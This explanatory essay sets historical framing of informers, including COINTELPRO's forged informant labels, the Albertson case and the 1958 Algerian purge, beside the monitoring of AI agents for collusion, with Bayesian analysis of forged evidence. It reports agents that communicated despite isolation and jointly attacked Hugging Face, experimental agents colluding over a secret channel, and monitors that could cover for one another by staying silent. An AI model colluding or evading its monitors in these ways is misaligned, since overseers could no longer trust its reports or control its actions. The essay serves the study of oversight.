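# Manufactured suspicion in underground groups and the detection of collusion among AI monitors

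## AI monitors, collusion and the worth of an accusation

An underground group that suspects a member of informing cannot go to the police or the courts. Its members have to gather the evidence, decide what it proves and carry out any punishment themselves. Security services have long exploited this. They recruit informers inside such groups, and they also make loyal members look like informers and leave the group to punish them.

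Companies that develop AI have recently begun using AI systems to monitor their AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, writing code and sending messages. A monitor reads another AI system's messages, actions or internal state and judges whether it is misbehaving. Some researchers propose that agents should also report on one another. AI systems that police each other have a weakness similar to that of guerrilla groups, because an enemy may be able to forge proof of betrayal.

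### Infiltration, snitch-jacketing and framing

Infiltration means placing or recruiting a hostile agent inside a group. The agent might be a police officer under a false name, or a long-time member who has started taking money. In snitch-jacketing, the enemy makes a loyal member appear to be an informer, perhaps with a forged letter or a rumour, and needs no agent inside the group. The FBI did this to members of American political groups between 1956 and 1971. Framing is the general term for fabricating or planting evidence to make an innocent person or agent appear guilty of informing or something else.

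Infiltrators pass on names and addresses, and one who rises high enough can send an operation into an ambush. Many groups have practised compartmentation, which means limiting what each member knows so that one betrayal exposes few others.

The search for an infiltrator also does harm, whether or not one exists. Members stop confiding in each other. Experienced people leave, or the group expels or kills them. Compartmentation offers less protection, because a frightened suspect under interrogation can name people at random, and each name starts another inquiry. All this takes the enemy little effort, since the group does the damage to itself. Searching is still not a mistake, because a group that never searches will keep its informers.

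### How AI monitoring works

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood, but the basic procedure is fairly simple.

Monitoring starts with a record of the agent's behaviour. This can include its messages, its tool calls (requests to run a program, open a file or fetch a web page) and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes it as now common to use a large language model (LLM) as the monitor and give it the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. The paper adds that, in AISI's tests of new models, many of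 the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

Some monitors examine a model's activations, the numerical activity inside it as it processes language, rather than its text. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recognise particular patterns in activations. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, a news article about work at the university's Witt Lab, explains how the lab trains probes on colluding agents and honest ones, then combines the signals across a group to see whether some members differ from the rest. The method needs access to a model's internals, which a developer has for its own models and anyone has for models with public weights.

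The monitor produces a score from this material. A probe outputs a number, while an LLM may give a rating or a plain verdict. The operator chooses a threshold, and any score above it raises an alert, which can trigger an automatic safeguard or bring in a human reviewer. A sanction is the penalty that follows a finding of guilt. In an underground group it may be expulsion or death. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists what an operator can do to an AI agent: lower its reward or reputation score, take away its tools, memory or communication channels, or exclude it from the system temporarily or permanently.

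Two numbers describe how well a monitor does at a given threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent members or agents it flags. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of guilty ones it catches. A lower threshold raises both. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often use AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random guilty case above a random innocent one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

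Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, illustrates the tradeoff between false alarms and missed violations. The agent used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people got tired of clicking "approve" and stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. Auto mode lets an AI classifier decide instead. The blog gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's test results, which cover single actions rather than whole agents. On 10,000 real tool calls, the classifier's first stage had a false-positive rate of 8.5%, which the full pipeline reduced to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. Fifty-two cases is a small sample, but misses also rose, from 1.8% to 5.7%, on a larger set of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out.

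A monitor that misses one bad action in six may still catch more than a human reviewer would. hyrax.dev's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports an Anthropic study with 1,053 paid testers, in which people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands that researchers had planted and the classifier caught 89%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 3% of individual permission requests. These are a company's figures about its own product, but they help explain why firms are handing this work to machines.

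The fullest example of AI monitors in use is OpenAI's system for watching the agents that work inside the company. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes its layers. Activation probes form layer 0, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and, finally, human responders. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and runs red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to defeat the system.

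OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That time is counted from the decision, so it doesn't measure the quality of the evidence behind it, much of which AI systems will presumably have gathered and sorted.

### Why monitors might collude

Collusion is secret cooperation among agents toward an end their operator has not approved. It has already happened among working agents. Oxford Engineering, drawing on an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them then coordinated a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A monitor could collude in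 such an attack just by not reporting what it had seen, and two monitors could cover for each other.

One reason to worry is that a monitor may be closely related to the agent it watches, or even a copy of it, with the same training and the same faults. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note that monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and that developers often build them from their own internal models. They want independent evaluators to test six claims from inside the companies, including the claim that the monitors can be trusted.

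Economists who study cartels offer another reason. Idowu and colleagues list the conditions under which human collusion tends to last: a few actors who meet repeatedly and can observe each other, clear gains for all of them, high barriers to newcomers, a way to punish defectors, and weak outside supervision. A fixed panel of monitors that read each other's reports all day would meet at least some of these conditions.

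There is also experimental evidence, though it concerns ordinary agents rather than monitors. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, gave groups of AI agents a joint task with a numerical score for the group's result, such as dividing up jobs. They then opened a secret channel between two of the agents, without telling them to collude. Across nineteen models, most showed some tendency to do so. The formal test compares scores. A coalition counts as collusive if

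F(normal operation) − F(with the coalition's choices) ≥ Δ,

where F is the group's score and Δ is a loss that the auditor fixes in advance. The formula measures damage and leaves intent out, so two honest but clumsy agents could fail it. That is partly why the researchers also had an LLM judge the conversations.

Conversations between agents can also mislead a monitor. Nakamura and colleagues found agents that made plans in text to collude but then often chose actions that were not collusive, which they call "collusion on paper". In one message that they print as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent claims the job of copying posters and suggests that the two of them avoid duplicating work, which most people would call teamwork. A monitor that read only messages could build a case against agents that had done no harm, even if no enemy had forged anything.

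A natural response to collusion is to set the possible colluders against each other. Idowu and colleagues propose borrowing from cartel law, where the first firm to confess escapes punishment. An AI platform could likewise grant immunity to the first agent that reports a scheme, or add dedicated whistleblower agents. They acknowledge that investigators may be unable to tell which agent caused a joint outcome, or whether it meant to, and that a developer can bring an agent back after a sanction as a slightly altered copy. This approach also relies on accusations, so much of its success depends on what an accusation is worth.

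### Guilt as a matter of odds

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work that out. In its odds form it reads:

odds of guilt after the evidence = odds of guilt before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a piece of evidence appears against the guilty than against the innocent. For a detector's flag, it equals recall divided by the false-positive rate. On the figures above, a flag from the first stage of Claude Code's classifier has a likelihood ratio of about 11, and a flag from the full pipeline about 200, though the higher ratio comes with more misses. A detector that flags everybody has perfect recall and a likelihood ratio of 1, so its accusations carry no information. Oxford Engineering quotes a researcher whose LLM judge did this, marking every run as collusion.

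Suppose a group of 1,000 has 20 traitors and 980 innocent members, so the odds that a member picked at random is guilty are 1 to 49. Some kind of evidence, such as a sighting near a police station, appears against 80% of the traitors and 1% of the innocent. The likelihood ratio is 80, which raises the odds of guilt for an accused member to 80 to 49, a probability of about 62%. The evidence implicates 16 traitors and about 10 innocent members. More than a third of the accused are innocent even though the evidence is good, because innocent members so heavily outnumber traitors in the group.

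If an enemy now plants the same evidence on a tenth of the innocent members, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 10.9% (the planted tenth, plus 1% of the other innocent members). Traitors are as likely to be caught as before, but about 107 innocent members are also accused, so the probability that an accused member is guilty drops to about 13%.

An enemy who runs informers will also want to protect them. Suppose it shields them well enough that the evidence appears against only 5% of them. One traitor then comes under suspicion, along with the same 107 innocents. An accused member has about a 0.9% chance of being a traitor, compared with 2% before there was any evidence. The evidence now points away from guilt, and unaccused members are more likely to be traitors (about 2.1%) than accused ones.

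| | Traitors accused (of 20) | Innocent accused (of 980) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an accused member is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest evidence | 16 | about 10 | 80 | 62% |
| Enemy plants evidence on a tenth of the innocent | 16 | about 107 | 7.3 | 13% |
| Enemy also shields its own agents | 1 | about 107 | 0.46 | 0.9% |

The group's leaders cannot see this table. They see only the accusations, which have jumped from about 26 to 123. They can discount these if they know about the forgery. But if they still trust the old rates, they will infer that there are roughly 143 traitors in a group of 1,000, seven times the true number, and the forged evidence will seem to confirm that the group is heavily infiltrated.

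Requiring a second piece of evidence works extremely well against honest error. Two independent signs, each as reliable as the sighting, would put the probability of guilt above 99%. The requirement fails if the same enemy can plant both signs. If every framed member has both signs against them, but a real traitor shows both only 64% of the time, the probability of guilt is about 11.5%, slightly lower than with a single sign. The second sign helps only if the forger could not have produced it, so it is important to establish provenance through a verifiable record of where each piece of evidence came from and who handled it.

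In practice a group doesn't know its false-positive rate, least of all how often its enemy forges evidence, so it has to guess. If it trusts the evidence too much, it punishes innocent people, as Algerian guerrilla commanders did in 1958. A group that has learned to expect forgeries can make the opposite error and dismiss true warnings. Russia's Socialist Revolutionaries did so for years while Yevno Azef, a paid police agent, ran their assassinations. Changing how much evidence the group requires reduces one error only by increasing the other. Each forgery the group exposes also helps its real informers, who can claim that the evidence against them is forged too.

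## The FBI's false informant labels, 1956–1971

The FBI's snitch-jacketing was part of COINTELPRO (from "counterintelligence program"), five secret programmes to disrupt American political groups. They targeted the Communist Party (from 1956), the Socialist Workers Party (1961), the Ku Klux Klan and other white supremacist groups (1964), black political organisations (1967), and the student and anti-war movement known as the New Left (1968). The Bureau closed them in April 1971, weeks after burglars stole files from one of its offices and the press published them.

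The fullest official account is the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), a staff report from the Senate committee under Frank Church that investigated the intelligence agencies in the mid-1970s. It draws on more than 20,000 pages of Bureau documents and on sworn testimony from the agents involved. Field offices proposed 3,247 actions, and headquarters approved 2,370 of them. About 28% of the effort went into turning members against one another or splitting groups that might have been allies. Snitch-jacketing was one way to do this, and all five programmes used it. Agents did not use the term "snitch jacket", which the committee's staff heard from people who knew about the campaign against the Black Panther Party, a black revolutionary organisation founded in California in 1966.

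### How the Bureau made someone look like an informer

Starting a rumour took the least effort, and the Bureau often had a genuine informant in place to do it. In San Diego it wanted to be rid of a man who gave advice about the military draft at a local message centre. By coincidence, he had been present when federal agents arrested one draft violator and had visited a house where another was staying just before that man's arrest. The Bureau's informant remarked at a meeting that this was strange. The field office later reported that everyone at the centre, and in related groups across the area, had ostracised the man. Anyone who checked the informant's story would have found that both facts about the arrests were true.

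Anonymous letters and phone calls also offered false explanations for things the group had already noticed. When police arrested five Panthers and released all but one, a local leader, FBI headquarters authorised a rumour that he was still in custody because he had made a deal. He then received an anonymous call saying that a rival leader had caused his arrest. In North Carolina, a newspaper printed a photograph of a prominent Panther talking to a policeman outside a house where there had been a shoot-out. The Bureau posted it to the party's national headquarters with a handwritten note that appeared to come from a woman in the party known to be disenchanted with him.

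Some of the letters were quite inventive. One, about a Panther leader in Washington, was written as if by a man who had shared a cell with him. It began by mentioning a traitor in Texas, whom the supposed cellmate said he had read about in the Panthers' newspaper. He then said he had seen the leader leave for a couple of hours with visitors whom the leader called his lawyers but who seemed more like police.

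The Bureau could also use a letter to hide its real source. Through electronic surveillance of the Panthers, it overheard a phone call by a woman in the party and learned where a fugitive was staying. After his arrest, it wrote to his half-brother, in a deliberately semi-literate scrawl, that she had turned the fugitive in to pay her rent. She had betrayed nobody, but the information had come from her call, and her name would have been on any list the Panthers made of people who knew the hiding place.

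At the University of South Carolina, local police helped the Bureau. An officer picked up two members of an anti-war student committee, supposedly to ask them about drugs. While they were with him, his radio operator called, as arranged, to say that the head of their committee had just phoned, that she wanted him to contact her, and that he already had her number.

Sometimes agents raised suspicion without accusing anyone. They openly questioned a group's members or contacts, which gave members a reason to look for an informer and left them to decide whom to suspect. In 1970 headquarters told fourteen field offices to simultaneously interview people who had been in touch with the Revolutionary Union, a Maoist group, so that they would conclude the group had informers near the top. In the summer of 1968 agents questioned members of a student group at Tougaloo College, in Mississippi, while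 they were home for the vacation. The field office reported that the students felt somebody at the college had betrayed them, and that many of them now took less part in the group.

An odder episode took place in Philadelphia in October 1959, when a legislative committee held hearings there on Communist activity. The committee subpoenaed one of the Bureau's targets but never called him to testify. The field office proposed that someone ask local Communist leaders how he had avoided testifying, so that they might decide he was cooperating with the investigators and force him out. The man was actually spying on the party for a private anti-Communist group, and he had annoyed the Bureau by repeatedly getting in its way. The leaders would have been right to distrust him, but for a false reason suggested by the Bureau, which had its own informants throughout the party.

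### The Albertson case

Forging an informant's written report took more work. In *Forgery by Typewriter*, Green (1984) describes letters from 1959 and 1960 in which J. Edgar Hoover, the Bureau's director, and its New York office discussed which Communist leader would be easiest to frame. Green, a party leader himself, obtained the letters under the Freedom of Information Act. Hoover wanted good samples of the target's handwriting and estimated that imitating two pages would take about 24 hours of continuous work. He advised against altering a typewriter to match a particular machine because that would take weeks.

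In 1964 the Bureau targeted William Albertson, executive secretary of the Communist Party in New York State and a Communist since his student days. According to an internal memorandum, it chose him because it considered him one of the party's most efficient and capable officials. The Bureau's laboratory forged an informant's report in his handwriting, on his usual kind of paper and with his type of ballpoint pen. The report described a recent party meeting and included a request for a raise from the FBI.

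At about one in the morning on 25 June, a person whose name the Bureau has redacted drove Albertson back to his own car. At half past three, agents found the driver's car, got in and left the report on the front seat, where Albertson had been sitting. According to Dickinson College's *Who was William Albertson?*, Albertson lent his own car to a friend, but the Bureau's log from that night shows that the report was left in the driver's car.

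By 30 June the report had reached Gus Hall, the party's national leader. The leadership showed it to handwriting experts, who, according to Green, said the writing was Albertson's. On 7 July, twelve days after the agents planted the report, the party expelled Albertson. Its newspaper called the evidence irrefutable and said he had lived a life of duplicity. Albertson answered publicly that the FBI had framed him, and an FBI spokesman had no comment.

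The party also expelled Albertson's wife and withdrew a scholarship from his son. Crank callers harassed the couple for months, and they had to change jobs and move house. The Bureau followed the party's reaction. A July report describes leaders trying to limit the damage from whatever Albertson might have given away, while some members doubted that the party had done the right thing.

Albertson died in 1972 after an accidental fall, without having cleared his name. The truth came out through a clerical mistake. In 1975 the Bureau released files about its Klan programme to Carl Stern, an NBC reporter, and included an unrelated document from January 1965 that credited the Bureau's counterintelligence work with the expulsion of a high Communist official. Someone had deleted Albertson's name at the top but missed it further down.

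Frank Donner, a lawyer with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), showed the files to Albertson's widow, Lillie, and in 1977 filed a claim for damages on her behalf. The ACLU followed with a lawsuit in 1984. The government tried to have the case dismissed on national security grounds, but two courts refused. In October 1989 the government agreed to pay her $170,000. During the case she obtained more than 30,000 pages of FBI documents about her family.

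The party did have informers close to its leadership in 1964. *The Challenges of Espionage and Counterespionage Ops*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes two of them, the brothers Morris and Jack Childs. It reproduces part of a 17-page Bureau memorandum from 1959 about trips Morris had made to the Soviet Union and China. The brothers kept informing for more than a decade after the party expelled Albertson.

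### Tests that a forger would have failed

The historian David Garrow, quoted by Dickinson College, describes the party's acceptance of the forgery as "knee-jerk". That is a little harsh, since the leaders consulted handwriting experts. But the examination could only rule out a clumsy forgery, because the handwriting would match whether Albertson had written the report or the Bureau's laboratory had forged it competently. Handwriting was the closest thing the party had to a mark that only one person can make, a purpose cryptographic signatures now serve.

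Since the handwriting could not distinguish a forged report from a genuine one, the odds of forgery depended on how often each kind turned up. Suppose the leadership contained five real informers, and each had one chance in 200 of losing a handwritten report each year. The party would find a genuine report about once every 40 years. If the Bureau planted a forged one every ten years, a report found on a car seat would be four times as likely to be forged as genuine, however well the handwriting matched. These figures are invented, and the party had no way to learn the true ones. Still, the leaders should have found it unusual that an experienced informer would leave a request for a raise in someone else's car.

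They could also have considered that anyone who could get into a parked car at night could have reached that seat. This would not have cleared Albertson, but it would have shown that only the handwriting linked the report to him.

The report's contents were a better test than its handwriting, because a forger can copy handwriting but can only write down what he already knows. To describe a party meeting, the Bureau needed a source who had been there or a microphone in the room. An accurate account was good evidence that the meeting had leaked, but it threw suspicion on everyone present. To single out Albertson, the report would have needed a detail that only he knew and that the party could confirm.

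A more demanding test would have been to keep the discovery secret and set a trap. The leaders could have given only Albertson some false news that the Bureau would want to act on, such as a made-up address for a fugitive. If agents had turned up there, the case against him would have been strong, because a forger who did not know the address could not have faked that result. The leaders would have had to tell him out of reach of any microphone, since a loyal man might have failed the test if the Bureau had overheard, as the woman with the tapped phone would have. If no agents had come, that would not have cleared him, because a careful handler may ignore a tip to protect a valuable informer. The trap would also have meant leaving a suspected informer in his post for weeks or months, which frightened people are reluctant to do.

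### What the Bureau recorded of the effects

Few cases are as well documented as Albertson's. Field offices had to report tangible results to headquarters, usually every ninety days. If they were unsure whether a Bureau action had caused something, they were instructed to count it as a result. Agents who reported a good result often received a letter of commendation or a bonus. Even so, the offices recorded results for only 527 actions of every kind, or 22% of those approved. The Church Committee gives no separate figure for informer labels, and in several of its examples the field office reported no result.

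The 22% is hard to interpret. The bonuses and the rule about doubt must have pushed it up. But an office could report only what its sources noticed, and a member who quietly stopped coming, or two friends who stopped confiding in each other, might never have appeared in a status letter. George C. Moore, who ran the section responsible for the Klan and black nationalist programmes, made a similar point in his testimony, though he had few results to show and so had reason to make it. He said he could count the policemen killed and the buildings burned in those years, but not the lives saved because suspicion had fallen on a leader.

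Where offices did report an effect from suspicion of informing, people had usually withdrawn or been pushed out by the group. The Indianapolis office reported that its interviews with Panthers had brought several under suspicion, and that the party had purged them. Offices also claimed at least four assaults as results of COINTELPRO, but none came from a planted informer label. The closest case was in San Diego, where police raided the Panthers' headquarters after a tip from the Bureau, and other members severely beat the woman who had let the officers in.

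### Which groups were vulnerable

Bureau witnesses thought their methods had worked best against the Klan, where they had the most informants. Moore called the Klan programme one of the most effective he had ever seen. Informants got Klan officers removed, provoked scandals and founded a rival Klan that had 250 members at its height. The Church Committee found that the programme was precisely targeted and made comparatively little use of techniques that risked serious harm to individuals. With so many real informants, the Bureau may have had less need to invent false ones. The Klan was worried enough about informants to look for them with lie detectors. After COINTELPRO had formally ended, the Bureau told a Southern newspaper editor about the lie detector tests, and it later reported that the resulting article had led a number of Klan officials to give up their activities.

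The historian John Drabble, who has studied the Klan programme in Mississippi and Alabama, also gives it a real part in the Klan's decline. The size of that part is hard to judge because federal prosecutions were hurting the Klan in the same years. In *There's Something Happening Here* (2004), the sociologist David Cunningham argues that the Bureau wanted to contain the Klan's violence but to eliminate the New Left.

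The FBI had less success with the New Left. In a July 1968 letter, it suggested twelve techniques to field offices, including creating the impression that leaders were informants. But none of the Bureau's witnesses believed that the New Left programme had been generally effective, partly because nobody could define the target. The movement's looseness probably protected it too. Many of its groups met openly and had few secrets for an informant to reveal, and no central leadership could expel a person from the whole movement. The tactic still harmed individuals, such as the draft counsellor in San Diego.

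The Communist Party was more vulnerable to false informant labels. In the 1950s, the government tried Communists under the Smith Act, which made it a crime to advocate overthrowing it. These trials and related proceedings revealed more than 100 informants, so members knew that a trusted comrade could be a government agent. The party was also disciplined, and its leaders could expel members, so a forger had to convince only a few people at the top.

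The Panthers were also vulnerable because they were already looking for informants, and there were many real ones. By January 1969 the party had begun a purge that included expelling police informants, and the Bureau told its offices to use the purge to spread suspicion about senior members. The Church Committee's companion report on informants, in *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports*, describes a "Ghetto Informant Program" that had over 7,000 informants at its height. They first served as listening posts for news of riots, and many were later assigned to attend "extremist" meetings. Panthers who saw informers everywhere were therefore exaggerating a real danger. Moore nevertheless thought the Klan programme had worked much better, because the Bureau started late against black groups and lacked informants who could influence them from within.

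### Killings of suspected informers

The Bureau knew that a false label could get a Panther killed. It wrote in a February 1971 document that the party had murdered two members it suspected of informing. That same month, headquarters rejected a plan to label an imprisoned Panther an informer, because he might die as a result. In March it approved two similar plans, apparently the cellmate's letter and the North Carolina photograph. These approvals are hard to reconcile with the agents' testimony that they did not authorise the technique when they had information that a group was killing suspected informers. Moore told the Church Committee that he knew of no violence resulting from a label. Asked whether that was due to luck or planning, he replied that "it just happened that way".

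Writers often attribute two deaths to snitch-jacketing. In one case, in May 1969, Panthers in New Haven, Connecticut, tortured and shot Alex Rackley, a 19-year-old member from New York, because they believed he was an informer. Less than four months earlier, the Bureau had told its offices to exploit the Panthers' purge, so it was trying to encourage this kind of suspicion. But none of the false labels described by the Church Committee was aimed at Rackley. The accusation came from inside the party, chiefly from George Sams, who later pleaded guilty to murder. Some Panthers came to believe that Sams was working for the government, in which case the accusation may have been planted, but nobody has proved that he was.

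Anna Mae Aquash, a Mi'kmaq activist from Canada, belonged to the American Indian Movement. Members began to suspect her of informing in 1975, four years after the Bureau had closed COINTELPRO. They had some reason to fear informants, because that March the movement had exposed its own head of security, Douglass Durham, as a paid FBI informant. She was shot dead in December on the Pine Ridge reservation in South Dakota. Juries convicted two men from the movement, Arlo Looking Cloud in 2004 and John Graham in 2010. Some activists believe that Durham or another informant started the rumour about her. This is plausible because the Bureau had used real informants that way before, but they have no document like the one that cleared Albertson to support it.

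## The French deception in Algeria and the purge of 1958

The Communist Party expelled William Albertson because of a forged report. Six years earlier, in Algeria, French deception helped start a purge in which guerrillas killed several hundred of their own people.

The Algerian war of independence began in November 1954. The National Liberation Front (FLN) led the revolt against French rule, and its armed wing, the National Liberation Army (ALN), divided the country into six districts called wilayas. Wilaya III was Kabylia, a mountainous region east of Algiers, and Colonel Amirouche took command of it in July 1957. The Kabyle politician Saïd Sadi interviewed Amirouche's men over decades and tells the story from the guerrillas' side in *Amirouche une vie deux morts un testament* (2010). Sadi admires Amirouche and wrote the book partly to defend his reputation.

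### Léger's agents in Algiers

In 1957 French paratroopers broke up the FLN's network in Algiers, torturing prisoners on a large scale. Captain Paul-Alain Léger recruited some of these prisoners and sent them back into the Casbah, the old Muslim quarter, to find their former comrades. The recruits were called "blues" after their workmen's blue overalls, which gave the operation its name, the *bleuite*. One of them, Hacène Ghandriche, kept corresponding with Yacef Saadi, the network's leader, who didn't know that Ghandriche had changed sides. The French captured Saadi that September.

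Léger then kept the network running with his own people in charge. In *A Savage War of Peace* (1977), the historian Alistair Horne describes how they wrote to Wilaya III, presenting themselves as the surviving leaders of the FLN in Algiers, and the guerrillas accepted them. According to Sadi, French military intelligence had been trying to spread distrust among the guerrillas since 1956, with limited results. Léger found this work too bureaucratic, and his superior, Colonel Yves Godard, let him operate in his own way.

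In Sadi's account, the trouble in Kabylia began when Léger abducted Lieutenant Hocine Salhi, a young officer whom Amirouche particularly valued. Amirouche went to the area himself with his secretary, Rachid Adjaoud. The guerrillas had good reason to think someone had betrayed Salhi.

### The prisoner who came back

A young woman called Rosa had just arrived in the same area from Algiers. She told the guerrillas that she had escaped from Barberousse prison and wanted to join them.

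Léger gave his version in his memoirs, *Aux carrefours de la guerre* (1983), and Horne tells much the same story. Rosa had been Léger's prisoner and had agreed to work for him, but he doubted that she meant it. He talked as if several officers in Kabylia were already working for him and let her see papers on his desk that seemed to confirm it. Then he released her, expecting her to report this to her own side.

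Adjaoud gave Sadi a different account. He said Amirouche found Rosa's story of her escape unconvincing and ordered him to win her confidence by promising to marry her and take her to Tunisia, where they could both study. By morning she had admitted that Léger had sent her to get close to the wilaya's command and report its position whenever she could. In this version she was simply a spy, and the papers played no part.

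Both accounts could be true. If Rosa had agreed to spy to get out of prison, she could have confessed to that truthfully, and her confession would have made whatever she had seen in Léger's office more believable. According to Horne, the guerrillas tortured her for names and then killed her. They should have wondered why an intelligence officer would leave the names of his agents where a prisoner could read them.

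### The purge

Amirouche told the officers of his council that they would have to judge their brothers, and that any suspect might be a member of their own family. He put Mohand ou Lhadj, an older commander with a reputation for good sense, on the commission of investigation. He also reported to the FLN's leaders in Tunis and asked them to send a commission of inquiry. Sadi found no trace of an answer, though Tunis did send the wilaya a telegram of congratulations.

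Djoudi Attoumi, who served at Amirouche's headquarters, describes the measures that followed. The guerrillas arrested young people who had come from Algiers and stopped taking recruits. They set up an interrogation centre in the Akfadou forest, with a team of investigators and a tribunal. In August 1958 Amirouche assembled officers and soldiers in the forest and asked what they thought, saying he didn't want history to remember him as a war criminal. Many encouraged him to continue. Speaking up for the suspects at that meeting would have taken some courage.

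Attoumi and others blame much of what happened on Ahcene Mahiouz, a zone commander who pursued suspects more relentlessly than anyone else. Mahiouz kept his command even though Amirouche knew what he was like. Laliam, a doctor who served with them, recalled joking with Mahiouz one winter about wanting a cup of coffee. Amirouche came out of the shadows and ordered Laliam to leave. A few minutes later he brought the coffee out himself and forbade Laliam to come within twenty kilometres of Mahiouz.

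Some suspects survived. Salah Mekacher was a schoolboy who had joined the guerrillas and worked on the wilaya's bulletin. His interrogators handcuffed him with wire but eventually cleared him, and decades later he still had scars on his wrists. Mekacher said he had talked to Amirouche about the danger of punishing innocent people. Amirouche conceded that it could happen, but asked what means a guerrilla army had to investigate cases properly, and said the one risk they must not take was endangering the struggle.

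The guerrillas had no prisons where they could hold suspects for long, and could hardly get them across the frontier to Tunisia. But the lack of prisons was also a reason to demand better evidence, because a tribunal cannot correct a mistake after executing the prisoner.

The purge also drove loyal members to the enemy. *Massacre in Algeria* (1958), a report from Algiers in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, describes how one of Amirouche's secretaries asked French officers in Tizi-Ouzou for protection because he had come under suspicion. The purge had therefore given the French a well-placed source.

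Sadi maintains that the purges touched every wilaya to some degree. Amirouche wrote to warn his fellow commanders that the French were infiltrating the ALN. This was true, and a warning from such a respected commander must have carried weight. When he met the head of neighbouring Wilaya IV to discuss the threat, Mahiouz interrupted to offer their guest a list of suspects, and Amirouche rebuked him twice. If other officers passed on such lists, confessions in one district could have led to arrests in the next without further effort by Léger.

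### How many died

The secretary who surrendered at Tizi-Ouzou told the French that Amirouche had killed more than 700 insurgents since June. He said he had seen a tribunal execute over 80 in one night. French troops then went into the Akfadou forest and reported finding more than 400 bodies.

Sadi gives lower figures from Amirouche's own side. Two veterans, Si Hmimi and Abdelhafid Amokrane, put the dead at 300 to 400, counting both guilty and innocent. Amar Azouaoui, who was secretary to Amirouche's successor and inherited the wilaya's papers, estimates 250 to 300. Sadi attributes a much higher figure, 6,000, to the secret services of Houari Boumediene, who ruled Algeria from 1965 and was hostile to Amirouche's memory. BookBeat's *Opération Bleuite, infiltration et d'intoxication pendant la Guerre d'Algérie*, a bookseller's description of a book on the operation, gives more than 4,500 for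 the ALN as a whole but cites no source.

The French count of bodies in a single forest exceeds the lowest estimates of the death toll, so if the count was right, those estimates are too low. But the French army had strong reasons to publicise an enemy massacre, and the defector needed the army's protection. The veterans had reasons to keep the number down. For Kabylia, a toll of several hundred fits most of the testimony from both sides. A total in the thousands would require many more deaths in the other wilayas, or many unrecorded deaths in Kabylia.

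### Deception, rivalry and the educated recruits

Nobody disputes that Léger ran a deception. People disagree about how much of the killing it explains, and those who have argued about it all had something at stake. Léger could take credit for crippling a guerrilla army. Amirouche's admirers could blame a clever enemy for the deaths, while Boumediene's circle preferred to blame Amirouche, whom they portrayed as a bloodthirsty man who hated intellectuals.

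Adjaoud, interviewed on film in 2009, admitted that innocent people had died and that he had tortured suspects himself. But he insisted that there had also been French agents, including officers who hid transmitters in the bushes. A former torturer has a motive to believe this, though it fits what the French are known to have been doing. Sadi divides the suspects into agents working for Léger, tired men who had voiced doubts about the war, and people against whom there was nothing at all. He doesn't estimate how many were in each group.

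Sadi also accepts that local hatreds made things worse. Some officers came from families that had feuded for generations, and a charge of treason was a convenient way to pursue a feud. Guerrillas in Kabylia had used false charges before. While Amirouche was still second-in-command, two "witnesses" persuaded his superior that a captain, Aïssa Boundaoui, had had an affair with a nurse, a charge that could have got him killed. Amirouche had a doctor examine the nurse, and the result cleared them both, but his superior still demoted Boundaoui.

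The charge that Amirouche hated educated people is harder to support. He filled his headquarters with students and teachers, and he used the wilaya's money to open a centre in Tunis for students going abroad to train. Adjaoud, a former young protégé of his, cried on camera as he denied the charge. But the purge could fall heavily on educated people even if Amirouche did not hate them. Students had left the cities to join the guerrillas after a strike in 1956, and Amirouche's men were now arresting young people from Algiers because Léger's agents came from there. A less educated officer who resented the newcomers could do a lot of harm while following orders.

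One of Sadi's explanations doesn't fit the dates. He suggests that Charles de Gaulle's offer of a "peace of the brave" confused the guerrillas and made anyone who wanted to discuss it look suspect. De Gaulle made that offer in October 1958, a month after the French reported the bodies in the forest, so it can't have caused the summer's killings, though it may have prolonged the suspicion.

### How forced confessions multiply suspects

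Torture explains how a few suspects could become hundreds. Innocent people confess under torture almost as readily as guilty ones, so the likelihood ratio of such a confession is close to 1 and it proves very little. Interrogators usually also want names. An innocent suspect has no accomplices to betray, but can make the pain stop for a while by naming friends or anyone else who comes to mind. The interrogators can then force these new suspects to confess in the same way.

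Mathematicians call this kind of growth a branching process. Suppose that each interrogated suspect names m people who were not already under suspicion, and that the group interrogates a share p of them. Each interrogation leads on average to m × p more. Starting from one suspect, the expected number of interrogations in round k is

(m × p)^k.

If m × p is greater than 1, the numbers grow from round to round. If it is less than 1, they shrink, and the expected total, including the first suspect, is 1 / (1 − m × p).

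Suppose each suspect names four people and the group interrogates half of them, so m × p is 2. The first suspect leads to two more, then four, then eight. The eighth round has 256 interrogations, which brings the total to 511. If the group instead interrogates only one in five of the people named, m × p is 0.8, and a single false accusation leads to an average of five interrogations in all before the purge dies out.

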